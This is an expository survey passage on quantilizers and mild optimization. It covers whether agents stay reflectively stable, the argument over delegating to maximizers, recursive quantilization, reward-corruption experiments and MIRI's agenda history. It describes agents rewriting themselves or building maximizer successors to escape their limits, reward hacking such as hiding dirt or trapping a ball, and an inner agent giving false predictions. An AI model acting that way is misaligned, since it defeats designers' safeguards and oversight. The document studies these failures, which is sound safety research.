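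## Whether a quantilizer would stay a quantilizer

A good choice of γ and q protects the designers only while the agent continues to quantilize. A capable agent may be able to edit its own code or write a second program to do its work. If the edited or new program maximizes U, the quantilizer's cap on the probability of each action does not apply to what that program does.

A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it would approve of a successor that uses the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the agent would approve of no other kind of successor. "Approve" means only that the rule permits the choice. *Reflective stability*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of an agent that values only paperclips, whose goal is stable because it tries to build only other paperclip maximizers. A satisficer's decision rule is consistent but not stable. With a threshold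 of 0.95, a satisficer can accept a satisficing successor that it expects to reach 0.95, but also a maximizer that it expects to reach 0.99.

### How satisficers turn into maximizers

Stuart Armstrong made the case against satisficers in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). Suppose a maximizer and a satisficer have the same utility function and face the same decisions. The maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes takes another. So, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers,

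E(U | a maximizer does the work) ≥ E(U | a satisficer does the work)

A satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold can also reach it by turning itself into a maximizer, which then carries out the plan. This may be easier for an agent that can already rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that unless designers have extremely good rules to prevent such self-modification, they should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers.

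Readers objected that a satisficer that already expects to meet its threshold has no reason to change. The inequality does show only that the change is allowed. But a commenter called BruceyB found a case in which a satisficer has to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since they meet her target. Her expected total is then

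½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which falls short. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be exactly 9. Rewriting herself is the only way to meet the target.

The example works because Sally chooses one move at a time. If she could settle her whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself, but she would then be acting just like a maximizer. This probably explains why Yudkowsky counts satisficers as reflectively consistent, while Armstrong wrote in 2017 that they are not. A satisficer in Sally's position cannot approve of a successor that satisfices move by move.

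Another commenter questioned the definition of a satisficer, because an agent that only requires an expected number of paperclips of at least 9 would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, for which the expected number is 10. It might be more natural to cap the number of paperclips that count and have the agent maximize the expected value of min(paperclips, 9), which would rule out the gamble. Armstrong replied to proposals of this kind that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Like the robot that has to paint one car pink, it can put enormous effort into becoming slightly more certain that it has met its target.

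### Agents that aim for a range

Armstrong returned to the question in two posts in April 2017. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. Such an agent will not in general become a maximizer, because a maximizer may exceed the upper limit.

The companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, works through a small case. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Chance removes one of the actions, and the agent chooses between the other two. Some of its possible policies are these:

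| Policy | Choice from 0 and 5 | Choice from 5 and 10 | Choice from 0 and 10 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.3 |
| Minimize | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Take 5 if possible, otherwise toss a coin | 5 | 5 | 0 or 10 | 5 |
| Prefer 0 to 5, 5 to 10, and 10 to 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The last policy's choices form a cycle, but it still does what the agent wants. Any agent that ranks the three actions in a fixed order ends up with 1.7, 3.3, 6.7 or 8.3, so becoming a maximizer with such a ranking would not help this agent. A satisficer is different because an acceptable policy always stays acceptable to it when expected utility rises.

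Armstrong admitted that the design does not rule out extreme plans. Suppose the action worth 10 is a dangerous plan and the action worth 0 is a useless one. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected utility of 5, which is within its limits, but it carries out the dangerous plan half the time.

The agent does not necessarily stay as it is, either. If the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11 and a random draw leaves only the first two, the agent cannot get an expected utility above 4. It does better to commit before the draw to a policy whose overall average falls within the range. For example, taking 4 whenever it can and otherwise tossing a coin between 0 and 11 averages 4.5. An agent can therefore avoid becoming a maximizer and still fail to preserve its own way of deciding. Defenders of the quantilizer have mostly argued that it would avoid becoming a maximizer.

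### The delegation argument

When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it took up the objection that a satisficer might build a maximizer. Maximizing can be an excellent way to satisfice, it replied, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer also has to respect γ, and γ may treat handing over the task as bizarre. The argument has four steps:

1. Let m be the total probability, under γ, of all the actions that hand the task to a maximizer.
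2. People rarely do this, so m is small.
3. A quantilizer can make a group of actions at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ.
4. The quantilizer therefore hands over the task with a probability of at most m/q.

If m is 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.01, the probability is at most 10⁻⁴ for each choice, even if delegating to the maximizer would score higher on U than any other action. The designers also don't have to write a rule that forbids delegation, which Armstrong had thought would be very hard to get right.

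The third step is Taylor's theorem, so the argument depends on whether m is small and on how many choices the agent makes. Over 10,000 independent choices, a person who delegates with probability 10⁻⁶ each time has about a 1 percent chance of delegating at least once. The quantilizer's chance could be as high as 63 percent. A single delegation may be permanent, because a maximizer that has taken over the task has no reason to hand it back to a quantilizer that will do worse on U.

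Yudkowsky defends quantilizers slightly differently, writing on Arbital that a quantilizer "isn't just as happy" to rewrite itself as a maximizer or to build a more powerful optimizer. Suppose a maximizer would make one outcome almost certain, and that this outcome has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under γ, his distribution over what happens if the agent does nothing. A 0.01-quantilizer can raise that probability to at most 10⁻⁷, so it can almost never build the maximizer, even if building one is an ordinary action.

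This second defence covers more cases but requires more of the agent, which must foresee what the maximizer would bring about. The agent may be unable to do this if the maximizer is more intelligent than it is. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe the general difficulty as trusting a future self to pursue the right goals without being able to predict exactly what it will do. They compare it to planning a drive through a new city without planning each step on foot.

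### Why a small chance is not a preference

Demski and Garrabrant doubted that quantilization would "tile". A design tiles if agents with that design build successors that share it, and those successors do the same. In their view, a quantilizer "has no special reason to preserve the quantilization algorithm" when it improves itself or builds new agents.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" doesn't prove that quantilizers fail to tile. It says that existing results on trusting successors cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold. Two problems make it hard to prove more. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust the output of their own reasoning turn out to be inconsistent, by Löb's theorem in logic. If agents instead trust their future selves for no reason, they tend to be consistent but may put off a task forever because they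 can always count on doing it later.

The objection and the delegation argument can both be right. A quantilizer ranks actions by U and samples them from γ, so how a successor would make decisions influences the choice only to the extent that it affects U or γ.

Suppose a 0.01-quantilizer could write either of two replacements for itself: a quantilizer with an expected proxy utility of 70, or a maximizer with an expected proxy utility of 90. Each has probability 10⁻⁶ under γ. The agent will write the maximizer with probability at most 10⁻⁴, as the delegation argument requires, but only because it seldom writes a successor at all. If both replacements are above the cut-off, it is equally likely to write either one. If the cut-off falls at 80, it may write the maximizer and will never write the quantilizer.

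An engineer who thought maximizers were dangerous would keep refusing to build them even after all their colleagues had started, but a quantilizer whose γ described those colleagues would become more likely to build one as more of them did.

### When people build optimizers all the time

Step 2 of the delegation argument says that people rarely hand tasks to maximizers. The bound for different values of m is as follows:

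| Probability of delegation under γ, m | Limit at q = 0.1 | Limit at q = 0.01 | Limit at q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

Once m is as large as q, the bound is 1, so it gives no protection. This could easily happen if γ describes people who write AI software for a living. Suppose a company asks its scheduling system to produce an improved version of itself, and γ describes how the company's engineers would do the job. Nine in ten would keep the step that picks at random among good schedules, and the tenth would remove it because the program then finds better schedules. If removing the step gives the highest U, a 0.1-quantilizer removes it every time.

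On a hard task, a quantilizer can end up building a maximizer even if plans to do so are rare under γ. A cancer cure might need a q of 10⁻¹², while plans that build a maximizer might have a probability of one in a million. Those plans would be a million times as common as direct cures, and if they also score highly, the quantilizer will almost certainly choose one. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* thinks this is the usual situation, because simple distributions over policies don't clearly separate the policies that create optimizers from the rest. The commenter concludes that there is always a region near the top of the ranking that consists mostly of policies that create an optimizer.

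The same commenter points out that Taylor's guarantee still holds in a sense. If γ often led people to build harmful optimizers, its expected hidden cost would be high, so designers who know that γ's cost is low also know that harmful delegation is rare under γ. It is unclear how they could know this. The optimizers people have built in the past may have done little damage because they were weak, which would make them poor evidence about the ones a more capable agent would build.

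Another commenter observed that basing γ on human behaviour removes part of the problem. People cannot rewrite their own decision procedures, so an accurate model of their behaviour assigns no probability to "stop being a quantilizer", but it can still assign some to "create a successor". The commenter saw no reason for the agent to choose to create a quantilizer if people were equally likely to create a quantilizer or a plain optimizer.

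Designers can't remove every optimizer from γ either. A driver who follows a route planner relies on a program that searches for the shortest route, and an agent that couldn't use such programs would be of little use. In the Arbital entry on mild optimization, Yudkowsky notes that even a thermostat forces part of the world to a chosen temperature. At many steps in an agent's own reasoning, taking the highest-ranked option would be as easy as taking a random good one. He suggests judging a successor by how hard it optimizes. If the first system counts as mild at some level θ, building a second system that is also mild at level θ could count as a mild solution, but building one that optimizes hard should not, even if building it takes very little effort.

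### Giving the agent a reason to randomize

"Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization" starts from a more general version of the tiling objection. If an agent judges everything by one utility function, a random mixture of actions can be optimal only if every action in the mixture is optimal by itself. An agent that sometimes takes a worse action could therefore get more utility by rewriting itself to stop. In the school-roof example, a 0.4-quantilizer raises 16.25 thousand dollars on average and an agent that always asks the sponsor raises 40 thousand, so giving up randomization is worth 23.75 thousand dollars as judged by U.

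The post's remedy is to have the agent plan for the worst case among all utility functions that differ little from U on average under γ. If the average hidden cost under γ is at most 3, the 0.4-quantilizer guarantees 8.8, while always asking the sponsor guarantees −20. An agent that compares possible rewrites of itself by what they guarantee will keep its randomization, however intelligent it becomes. This gives it the special reason to stay a quantilizer that Demski and Garrabrant found missing.

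The agent also has to keep this attitude as it learns about the world. The post proves that it can, if it revises its set of possible utility functions in a certain way. After any series of observations, the agent expects to do at least as well by optimizing for the revised set as by rewriting itself to pursue something else. Awkwardly, the revision depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose there are two candidates for the true utility function, and the agent's plans for rainy days already score very well on one of them. On a dry day it can concentrate on the other, since the worst case depends only on the candidate with the lower score.

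The commenter who defended Taylor's guarantee liked this framework but thought most of the difficulty lay in the assumption about γ's average error, which would be enough to make an ordinary quantilizer stable too. The theorem is also about whether an agent keeps its goal after new observations, which is not quite the same as whether it avoids plans that get round its own randomization. The commenter thought the framework helps most if the agent treats its creations' actions much like its own, since it can then work out that building a particular optimizer would be bad. But an agent that is wary of all unfamiliar states of the world may also have an incentive to stop people from creating them.

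### The other-izer problem

Yudkowsky's name for the wider search is the "other-izer" problem. As Arbital's *Other-izing* states it, the task is to find a way of optimizing that suits an agent with limited computing power and is reflectively stable, or at least reflectively consistent. The entry explains why three familiar methods fall short:

- Maximizing requires the expected utility of every possible action, which no realistic agent can calculate.
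- Satisficing is easier to carry out but can be wasteful. If the threshold is 0.95 and the agent has a policy worth 0.98, it may still follow a worthless policy about 3 percent of the time. It may also turn into a maximizer.
- Meliorizing means keeping the current policy until a better one turns up. A meliorizer can approve of another meliorizer, but becoming a maximizer may have a higher expected utility still.

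Yudkowsky also wanted mild optimization to have a stable setting for how hard the agent tries. A quantilizer has such a setting, q, and he described the quantilizer as possible incremental progress toward stability. The other-izer problem still only specifies what a solution would have to do.

### Recursive quantilization

In July 2018 Abram Demski proposed a way to address another gap, the need for a trusted base distribution γ. If the designers don't know which distribution is safe, the system could learn one from human feedback. But learning is also a search, and it may find a distribution that only looks safe. Demski suggested quantilizing that search too, which requires a safe distribution over distributions, and so on through higher levels. The system would start with very broad views about what is safe, so at first it would barely optimize and would mostly ask people questions. What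 it learned at one level would carry over to the others as a general sense of which ways of solving a problem are suspicious. Demski's main worry was that people would find it hard to give useful feedback even a few levels up, where they would be judging distributions over distributions of plans.

Demski's follow-up, *Recursive Quantilizers II*, revised the model. The system now selects among question-answering programs, each of which can also propose a safe distribution and a way of scoring other programs:

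1. People supply a first safe distribution over these programs and a first scoring rule, and the system quantilizes.
2. It draws two programs from the result. One supplies a new scoring rule and the other a new safe distribution.
3. It quantilizes again with these, and repeats the process until another round changes nothing.

A separate, independently chosen program judges each program and may catch its mistakes. The system also keeps quantilizing each round because its designers built the loop that way. But the programs the loop produces can still become riskier. If the first distribution leads to catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁶ and q is 0.01, the risk is at most 10⁻⁴ after one round. If each round starts from a distribution as risky as the last round's output, the limit rises to 10⁻² after two rounds and 1 after three.

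Because the choice is random, the system may also draw a poor scoring rule, which then helps to select the programs that write the next one, and nothing in the process necessarily corrects the error. Demski also expected that for every program that fits the human data and leads towards the intended values, there would be many that fit less well and lead just as coherently towards other values. Catastrophic programs might then make up a larger share of the safe distribution than q, the small fraction the system has to select to hit its target, and the bound would guarantee nothing. These problems led Demski to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

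Suggestions in the comments include sampling only programs close to the current one, and stopping if a new program is not an improvement. Another is to require each round to have half the previous round's chance of catastrophe. If the first round's risk were 10⁻⁴, the total risk over any number of rounds would stay below 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the earlier programs would be estimating that risk, and a single bad estimate could lead to a catastrophe.

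## Experiments in simulated environments

Researchers have tested quantilizers in simulation at least twice, in 2017 and in 2019. Both studies gave agents a reward with a known flaw and separately measured how well the agents did what the designers wanted.

### False rewards on a grid

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states of the world. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the agent sees only the observed one. The two differ in a corrupt state. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

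Without further assumptions, no agent can do well. The robot may suspect that the reward for showering is false, but the reward for baking cakes could be false too. Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that at most a known share x of the states is corrupt. They also assumed an easy world, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and good states are plentiful. In such a world, at least half of all states are worth 0.5 or more, at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more, and so on.

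Even in this easy world, a maximizer can miss almost all the available true reward if the state with the highest reading is corrupt. An agent that treats readings only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly, because once it decides which reading best indicates a high true reward, it goes wherever it finds that reading.

The quantilizing agent wanders at random until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from all the states with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. Unlike in Taylor's design, the cut-off is a score instead of a share of probability. The base distribution is uniform over states and contains no information about human behaviour. The guarantee comes from counting states:

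1. At least a share 1 − δ of all states has a true reward of δ or more.
2. In the worst case, every corrupt state also passes the cut-off and is worth nothing. The agent then picks a corrupt state with probability at most x / (1 − δ).
3. The agent's long-run average true reward is therefore at least δ · (1 − x / (1 − δ)).

The best cut-off is δ = 1 − √x, which guarantees an average of at least (1 − √x)². If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the agent averages at least 0.94, so its regret (the shortfall from the best possible average) is at most about 0.06. The guarantee falls to 0.64 when 4 percent of states are corrupt and to 0.25 when a quarter are.

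For the experiment, Everitt and colleagues used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 and was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The quantilizer's competitors were two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run reward of each action. The first took a random action a tenth of the time, and the second, softmax, chose actions at random but favoured those with higher estimates. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The average true rewards were as follows, with a last column calculated from the quantilizer's definition:

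| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Expected for any of these δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

Q-learning found the corrupt tile and stayed there, with an observed reward of about 0.92. With four goal tiles, the quantilizers had almost the same observed reward, but their true reward was at least 70 times higher. These figures are averages, and individual runs vary widely because each settles on one tile. Five tiles pass the cut-off when there are four goals, so about one run in five should settle permanently on the corrupt tile. This is five times the tile's share of the grid, which Taylor's cap allows for q = 5/25. If the corrupt tile stood for a disaster, this agent would be far too dangerous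 to use.

No tile has an observed reward between 0.1 and 0.9, so all three values of δ select the same tiles and should give the same result. The results are roughly the same with two or four goals, but with one goal the true reward drops from 0.378 to 0.049 as δ rises. The definition can't explain this drop, so it probably comes from how the agent was programmed or how it explored. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues gave only the four-goal results and wrote that different values of δ "give similar results".

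The grid doesn't test the regret bound either. At δ = 0.8, the proof requires at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, and the grid has at most four. The quantilizer did well with four goals because good tiles outnumbered corrupt ones among the high-scoring tiles.

Softmax also chooses at random, but over actions rather than states. Suppose one door leads to an honest state worth 0.99 and nine doors lead to a corrupt state that shows 1. An agent that picks a door at random ends up in the corrupt state nine times in ten, while one that first picks between the two states at random ends up there half the time.

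In most tasks, an agent can't earn reward by standing still, so it has to sample among policies. If the highest-scoring policies all pass through the same corrupt state, choosing among them at random gives no protection. Everitt and colleagues defined a general agent that samples among policies whose rewards come from separate sets of states. This agent must first estimate the value of every fixed policy, and even the 25-tile grid, with five possible moves per tile, has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies. The researchers described the agent as unsuitable for practical use.

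### Human demonstrations in three games

Carey used human players as the base distribution and modified three standard test environments so that the proxy reward differed from the true one:

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car between two hills | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
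| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the episode plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time with the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The experimenter played Mountain Car by hand. Carey and a student volunteer played Hopper for about four hours in all. The counts given for the two players add up to 3,735, which is 100 less than the stated total. The pinball games came from a public collection of Atari recordings.

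Each quantilizer was a neural network trained by behavioural cloning, that is, to predict what the player did in each situation. Its training data were the top fraction q of the recorded games, ranked by proxy reward. At q = 1 it was trained on all the games, which is plain imitation. The maximizers were reinforcement learners trained on the proxy, using SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for Hopper and Rainbow for Video Pinball.

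Carey ran the quantilizers with five random seeds. The main text gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The caption is probably right, since the discussion of the results relies on q = 0.01.

In all three environments, the maximizers had a high proxy reward but a low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them on true reward. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation, and the more lenient quantilizers were about as good as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizers but not consistently of imitation. Imitation is the more important comparison, because designers who can copy people don't need a proxy.

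### Why the best result came without a guarantee

Video Pinball is the only one of the three with a useful guarantee, since its proxy omits only a penalty. The guarantee limits how much a quantilizer can lose to that penalty, but it doesn't ensure that the quantilizer outperforms imitation. If the human players seldom trapped the ball, imitation lost little to the penalty, and a quantilizer could beat it only by scoring more points. Carey found no clear trend in the pinball score as q fell, so training on the higher-scoring games didn't reliably produce a higher-scoring player.

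In Hopper, players who leaned forward more tended to do better, so ranking their games by lean picked out the more skilful play. This correlation failed only when PPO pushed the lean far beyond the players' range. A quantilizer suits this kind of proxy, which is informative within the range of human behaviour but misleading outside it.

Hopper also had the most data. At q = 0.01, about 38 of its games remain, compared with 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball, where a deep network had to learn to play from screen images.

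Later work on imitation gives some support to this explanation. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced "percentile behaviour cloning", which is Carey's procedure with the true reward used for the ranking. On one dataset for a simulated reaching task, cloning everything scored 5.4, cloning the top 40 percent 10.7, and cloning the top 10 percent 33.1. Selection can therefore help a lot when the ranking is good. With little data, however, the paper suggests that learning from all the games can work better. One reason, according to *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), is that poor games may still contain useful information about how to act in the environment, which cloning only the top fraction throws away.

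*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) reports a similar loss on physical robots. On the hardest of four tasks, keeping only the best half of the demonstrations lowered the average score from 0.82 to 0.72. The standard deviations were around 0.2, so this is weak evidence.

Carey names two gaps between the theorem and the experiments. The quantilizer has only a sample of games from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. The Hopper agents also departed from the theory by averaging actions. With the keyboard, a player could push each joint fully one way, fully the other way or not at all. The trained agent applied the average of the pushes it predicted, so it could make a one-third push that no player could have made. Taylor's guarantee doesn't extend to actions outside the support of γ, so it wouldn't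 have covered this agent even if hidden effects in Hopper could only be harmful.

### What small environments can reveal

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of simple test environments and described them as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is unlikely to be safe in a complicated setting where testing is much harder. The maximizers' failure on these checks is therefore informative, but passing them is weaker evidence, especially about agents far more capable than the ones tested.

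Quantilizers are meant for harms that nobody has identified, but the experimenters already knew the flaw in the reward. Carey could measure the pinball penalty because he had a function that detected when the ball was between the bumpers. A designer with that function could have added the penalty to the reward.

Tests this small also cannot detect rare harms. If none of Hopper's 3,835 demonstrations contained a particular dangerous movement, an exact 0.01-quantilizer could still make that movement in as many as 8 percent of its episodes, by the earlier reasoning about disaster-free records. Five seeds per setting would provide little evidence about a one-in-a-million risk.

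The experiments also used tasks that people could already do, so there were good games to select. According to *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), the best performance in the dataset limits what cloning a top fraction can achieve. The experiments therefore don't show whether a quantilizer could safely find a cure that no person has found. None of these agents could rewrite itself or build a maximizer, so the dispute about delegation remains untested.

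Experimenters could still use small environments to answer the narrower question of whether a trained network respects the cap on probability ratios. They could count how often the players and the trained agent each take a given action, then check whether the agent's rate exceeds 1/q times the players' rate. Carey compared rewards, which can be high even if the agent breaks the cap on some rare action.

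### After 2019

No further direct test of a quantilizer in a simulated environment seems to have appeared between 2020 and late 2026. Nearly all the posts that LessWrong lists under quantilization are theoretical. *AISC team report* (2023) describes a project that set out to investigate variations on the quantilizer but left experiments with soft optimization for later.

The team simulated the kind of noisy proxy discussed in the debate about trimming, with much larger errors for some actions than for others. Actions with moderately high proxy values were best on average, while those with the highest values were hardly better than an action picked at random. A quantilizer with a very small q would select only actions with the highest proxy values, so it would gain almost nothing over its base distribution.

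Other researchers have tried different remedies for flawed rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives when to stop training, before performance can start to fall on any reward function in a set of candidates for the true reward. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests its method in grid and simulated robot environments, some of which are well suited to a quantilizer. It compares the method with an agent trained on the true reward, an agent that stops learning, and the ordinary learner the method builds on, but not with a quantilizer.

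A recent cleaning task could serve as a model for a new comparison. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The first hides any dirt it stands on, and the second carries the dirt to a bin. Their average proxy rewards are 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards are 0.0 and 3.6. The maximum proxy reward is 24, so maximizing it gives almost no reason to choose the policy that carries dirt to the bin.

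Suppose that one human cleaner in a hundred hides the dirt, and that nearly all the honest cleaners also score 24. A quantilizer that divides probability among tied actions in proportion to γ would then hide the dirt only about 1 percent of the time, even though the proxy can't tell the policies apart. If the floor were larger, and honest cleaners ran out of time and scored 20, only the dirt-hiders would get the top score, and a 0.01-quantilizer would hide the dirt every time. A related pattern appears in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where most of the language models tested exploited flaws more often as the games became harder.

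## Why MIRI's agenda lapsed after 2017

Taylor proposed the quantilizer before MIRI wrote its 2016 agenda, and Kosoy, Demski and Carey published most of their work on the idea after MIRI had turned to other problems. The agenda itself was active for about a year. MIRI described the original plan, the disappointing first results and the eventual loss of interest in its posts, but explained the change only briefly. Taylor gave a fuller explanation when she stopped working on the agenda.

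### The plan and its first results

In August 2016, MIRI published its research plans for the coming year. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that Taylor was leading the machine learning programme. He expected modest progress from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey, who was about to join as an assistant research fellow. Because the programme was so new, he found it harder to say whether it would produce a breakthrough.

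MIRI's staff had spent much of the first half of 2016 writing up earlier results and new proposals, and Soares looked forward to a few months of uninterrupted research at the end of the year. In a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished, MIRI reported holding a machine learning workshop on three of the agenda's eight topics: environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimization.

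Soares published his assessment of the year the following April in MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017). He scored each research area from 1 to 5, where 1 means limited progress, 2 weak-to-modest, 3 modest, 4 modest-to-strong and 5 sizable. The score depends on the largest technical result in an area, so ten modest results earn the same 3 as one. The scores also can't be added up, because three years of limited progress are not worth one year of modest progress.

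| Research area | 2015: forecast | 2015: result | 2016: forecast | 2016: result | 2017: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (probabilities for unproven mathematics; models of a world that contains the agent) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection (reasoning about smarter successors) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
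| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI classed most work on the 2016 agenda under error tolerance or value specification, though it warned that the work did not fit neatly. These were the only two areas that fell short of their forecasts in 2016. Error tolerance, which includes mild optimization, scored no higher than in 2015, when Taylor introduced the quantilizer.

Soares forecast limited progress in both areas for 2017. These forecasts covered only research that MIRI would make public, and they reflected how many hours its researchers would spend on an area as well as how hard he thought the problems were. He could also be badly wrong, as he was in his 2016 forecast for Vingean reflection. But he recorded the 2017 forecasts on March 21, less than a year after MIRI announced the agenda, and by then he no longer expected it to produce much public research.

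### New priorities in 2017

The April post also reported that senior staff now thought AGI might arrive sooner than they had believed. Money and talent were flowing into AI research, and leading groups such as DeepMind and OpenAI said they aimed to build general intelligence. Within months, DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the strongest, without a large conceptual advance. The change of view was moderate. MIRI's researchers disagreed about timing, and their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035.

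MIRI planned to spend the year exploring very preliminary new directions and to keep that work unpublished until at least late 2017. Publishing a safety result might also help someone build more capable AI, which could bring AGI closer and leave less time for safety research. Keeping the work private would also save researchers from weighing that risk each time they found something. MIRI was also hiring software engineers to build and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

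By this time Taylor was working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on a problem outside the agenda's eight topics. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, predicts using every computable explanation of its data, giving more weight to simpler ones. Some of these explanations are programs complex enough to contain agents with goals. Such an agent might predict accurately until a system using this method relied on it, then make false predictions that served its own goals. MIRI called this problem a recent priority, most closely related to naturalized induction in its 2014 agenda.

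In the April post, MIRI did not announce any retreat from the machine learning agenda. It promised to write about task-directed AGI and about ways to limit the scope of an AI system's problem-solving, which is close to mild optimization.

The first public sign of trouble came from Taylor, in a review of the agenda that MIRI's *June 2017 Newsletter* linked to (Bensinger, 2017). Speaking only for herself, she wrote that she had stopped working on the agenda's problems and that progress on them had been slow. She reported concrete ideas on only one topic, inductive ambiguity identification, where Carey had helped her, and she now suspected that this line of work was a dead end. On many of the other problems, she said, she and her colleagues had a slightly better but still vague understanding, which had not brought them closer to a solution.

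MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) announced changes to the institute's research staff on July 4. Later that month, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) listed four new full-time researchers: Marcello Herreshoff, Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski. It also reported that LaVictoire and Taylor, two of the three researchers who had committed themselves to the agenda in May 2016, had left. MIRI wrote that its research priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting these staff changes.

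The newsletter did not mention Critch or Carey. MIRI later reported, without giving names or dates, that the researchers who had worked on the agenda had moved on to other projects "on good terms". Taylor eventually published a critical account of her time at MIRI, describing growing secrecy and repeated attempts by Soares and Yudkowsky to persuade colleagues that AGI was near. A former colleague broadly confirmed both points but thought the two men were sincere. The colleague also did not remember being forbidden to know roughly what others were working on.

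### What MIRI reported in 2018

In November 2018, MIRI published its review of 2017, in which it said it had reduced its focus on the machine learning agenda that year. It still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had so far found work on them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It gave no other reason. The review also listed a workshop on the agenda in 2017, so MIRI had not dropped the subject completely.

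MIRI publicly disclosed that it had reduced work on the agenda, but with less publicity than it gave the launch, which had included announcements and a full paper. It reported the reduction plainly in two sentences of an official review, published almost a year after the end of the year it covered. MIRI apologized for the delay. It had wanted to publish its 2018 plans first, because they explained much of the reasoning behind its new work. Readers of MIRI's newsletters could have read Taylor's account 17 months before the review appeared.

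The review also makes it hard to tell how much progress MIRI made on the agenda's problems in 2017, because MIRI had stopped scoring error tolerance and value specification. Garrabrant had reorganized the 2014 agenda into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can hand a task to another agent, such as an AI system or its own successor, and be sure that agent will do what was intended. In a December 2017 fundraising appeal, MIRI put most of the machine learning agenda under robust delegation.

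Robust delegation scored 4 for 2017 against a forecast of 1, but this is weak evidence that the agenda was doing well, because most of the work MIRI cited in support was of a different kind. That work included progress on the tiling problem, a classification of the forms of Goodhart's law, a new framework by Kosoy for learning what people value, and a paper by Carey on when an AI system that is learning people's preferences might disobey them. The classification of Goodhart's law bears on mild optimization because it helps explain why strongly optimizing a proxy goes wrong, but it is not a method for making a system optimize less.

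Taylor's last project at MIRI had more influence on the institute's later plans. In 2017 MIRI added a new category, subsystem alignment, which is the problem of keeping the parts of an AI system from working towards goals of their own. MIRI called this one of its more significant changes that year and named a piece by Taylor among the discussions that had prompted it.

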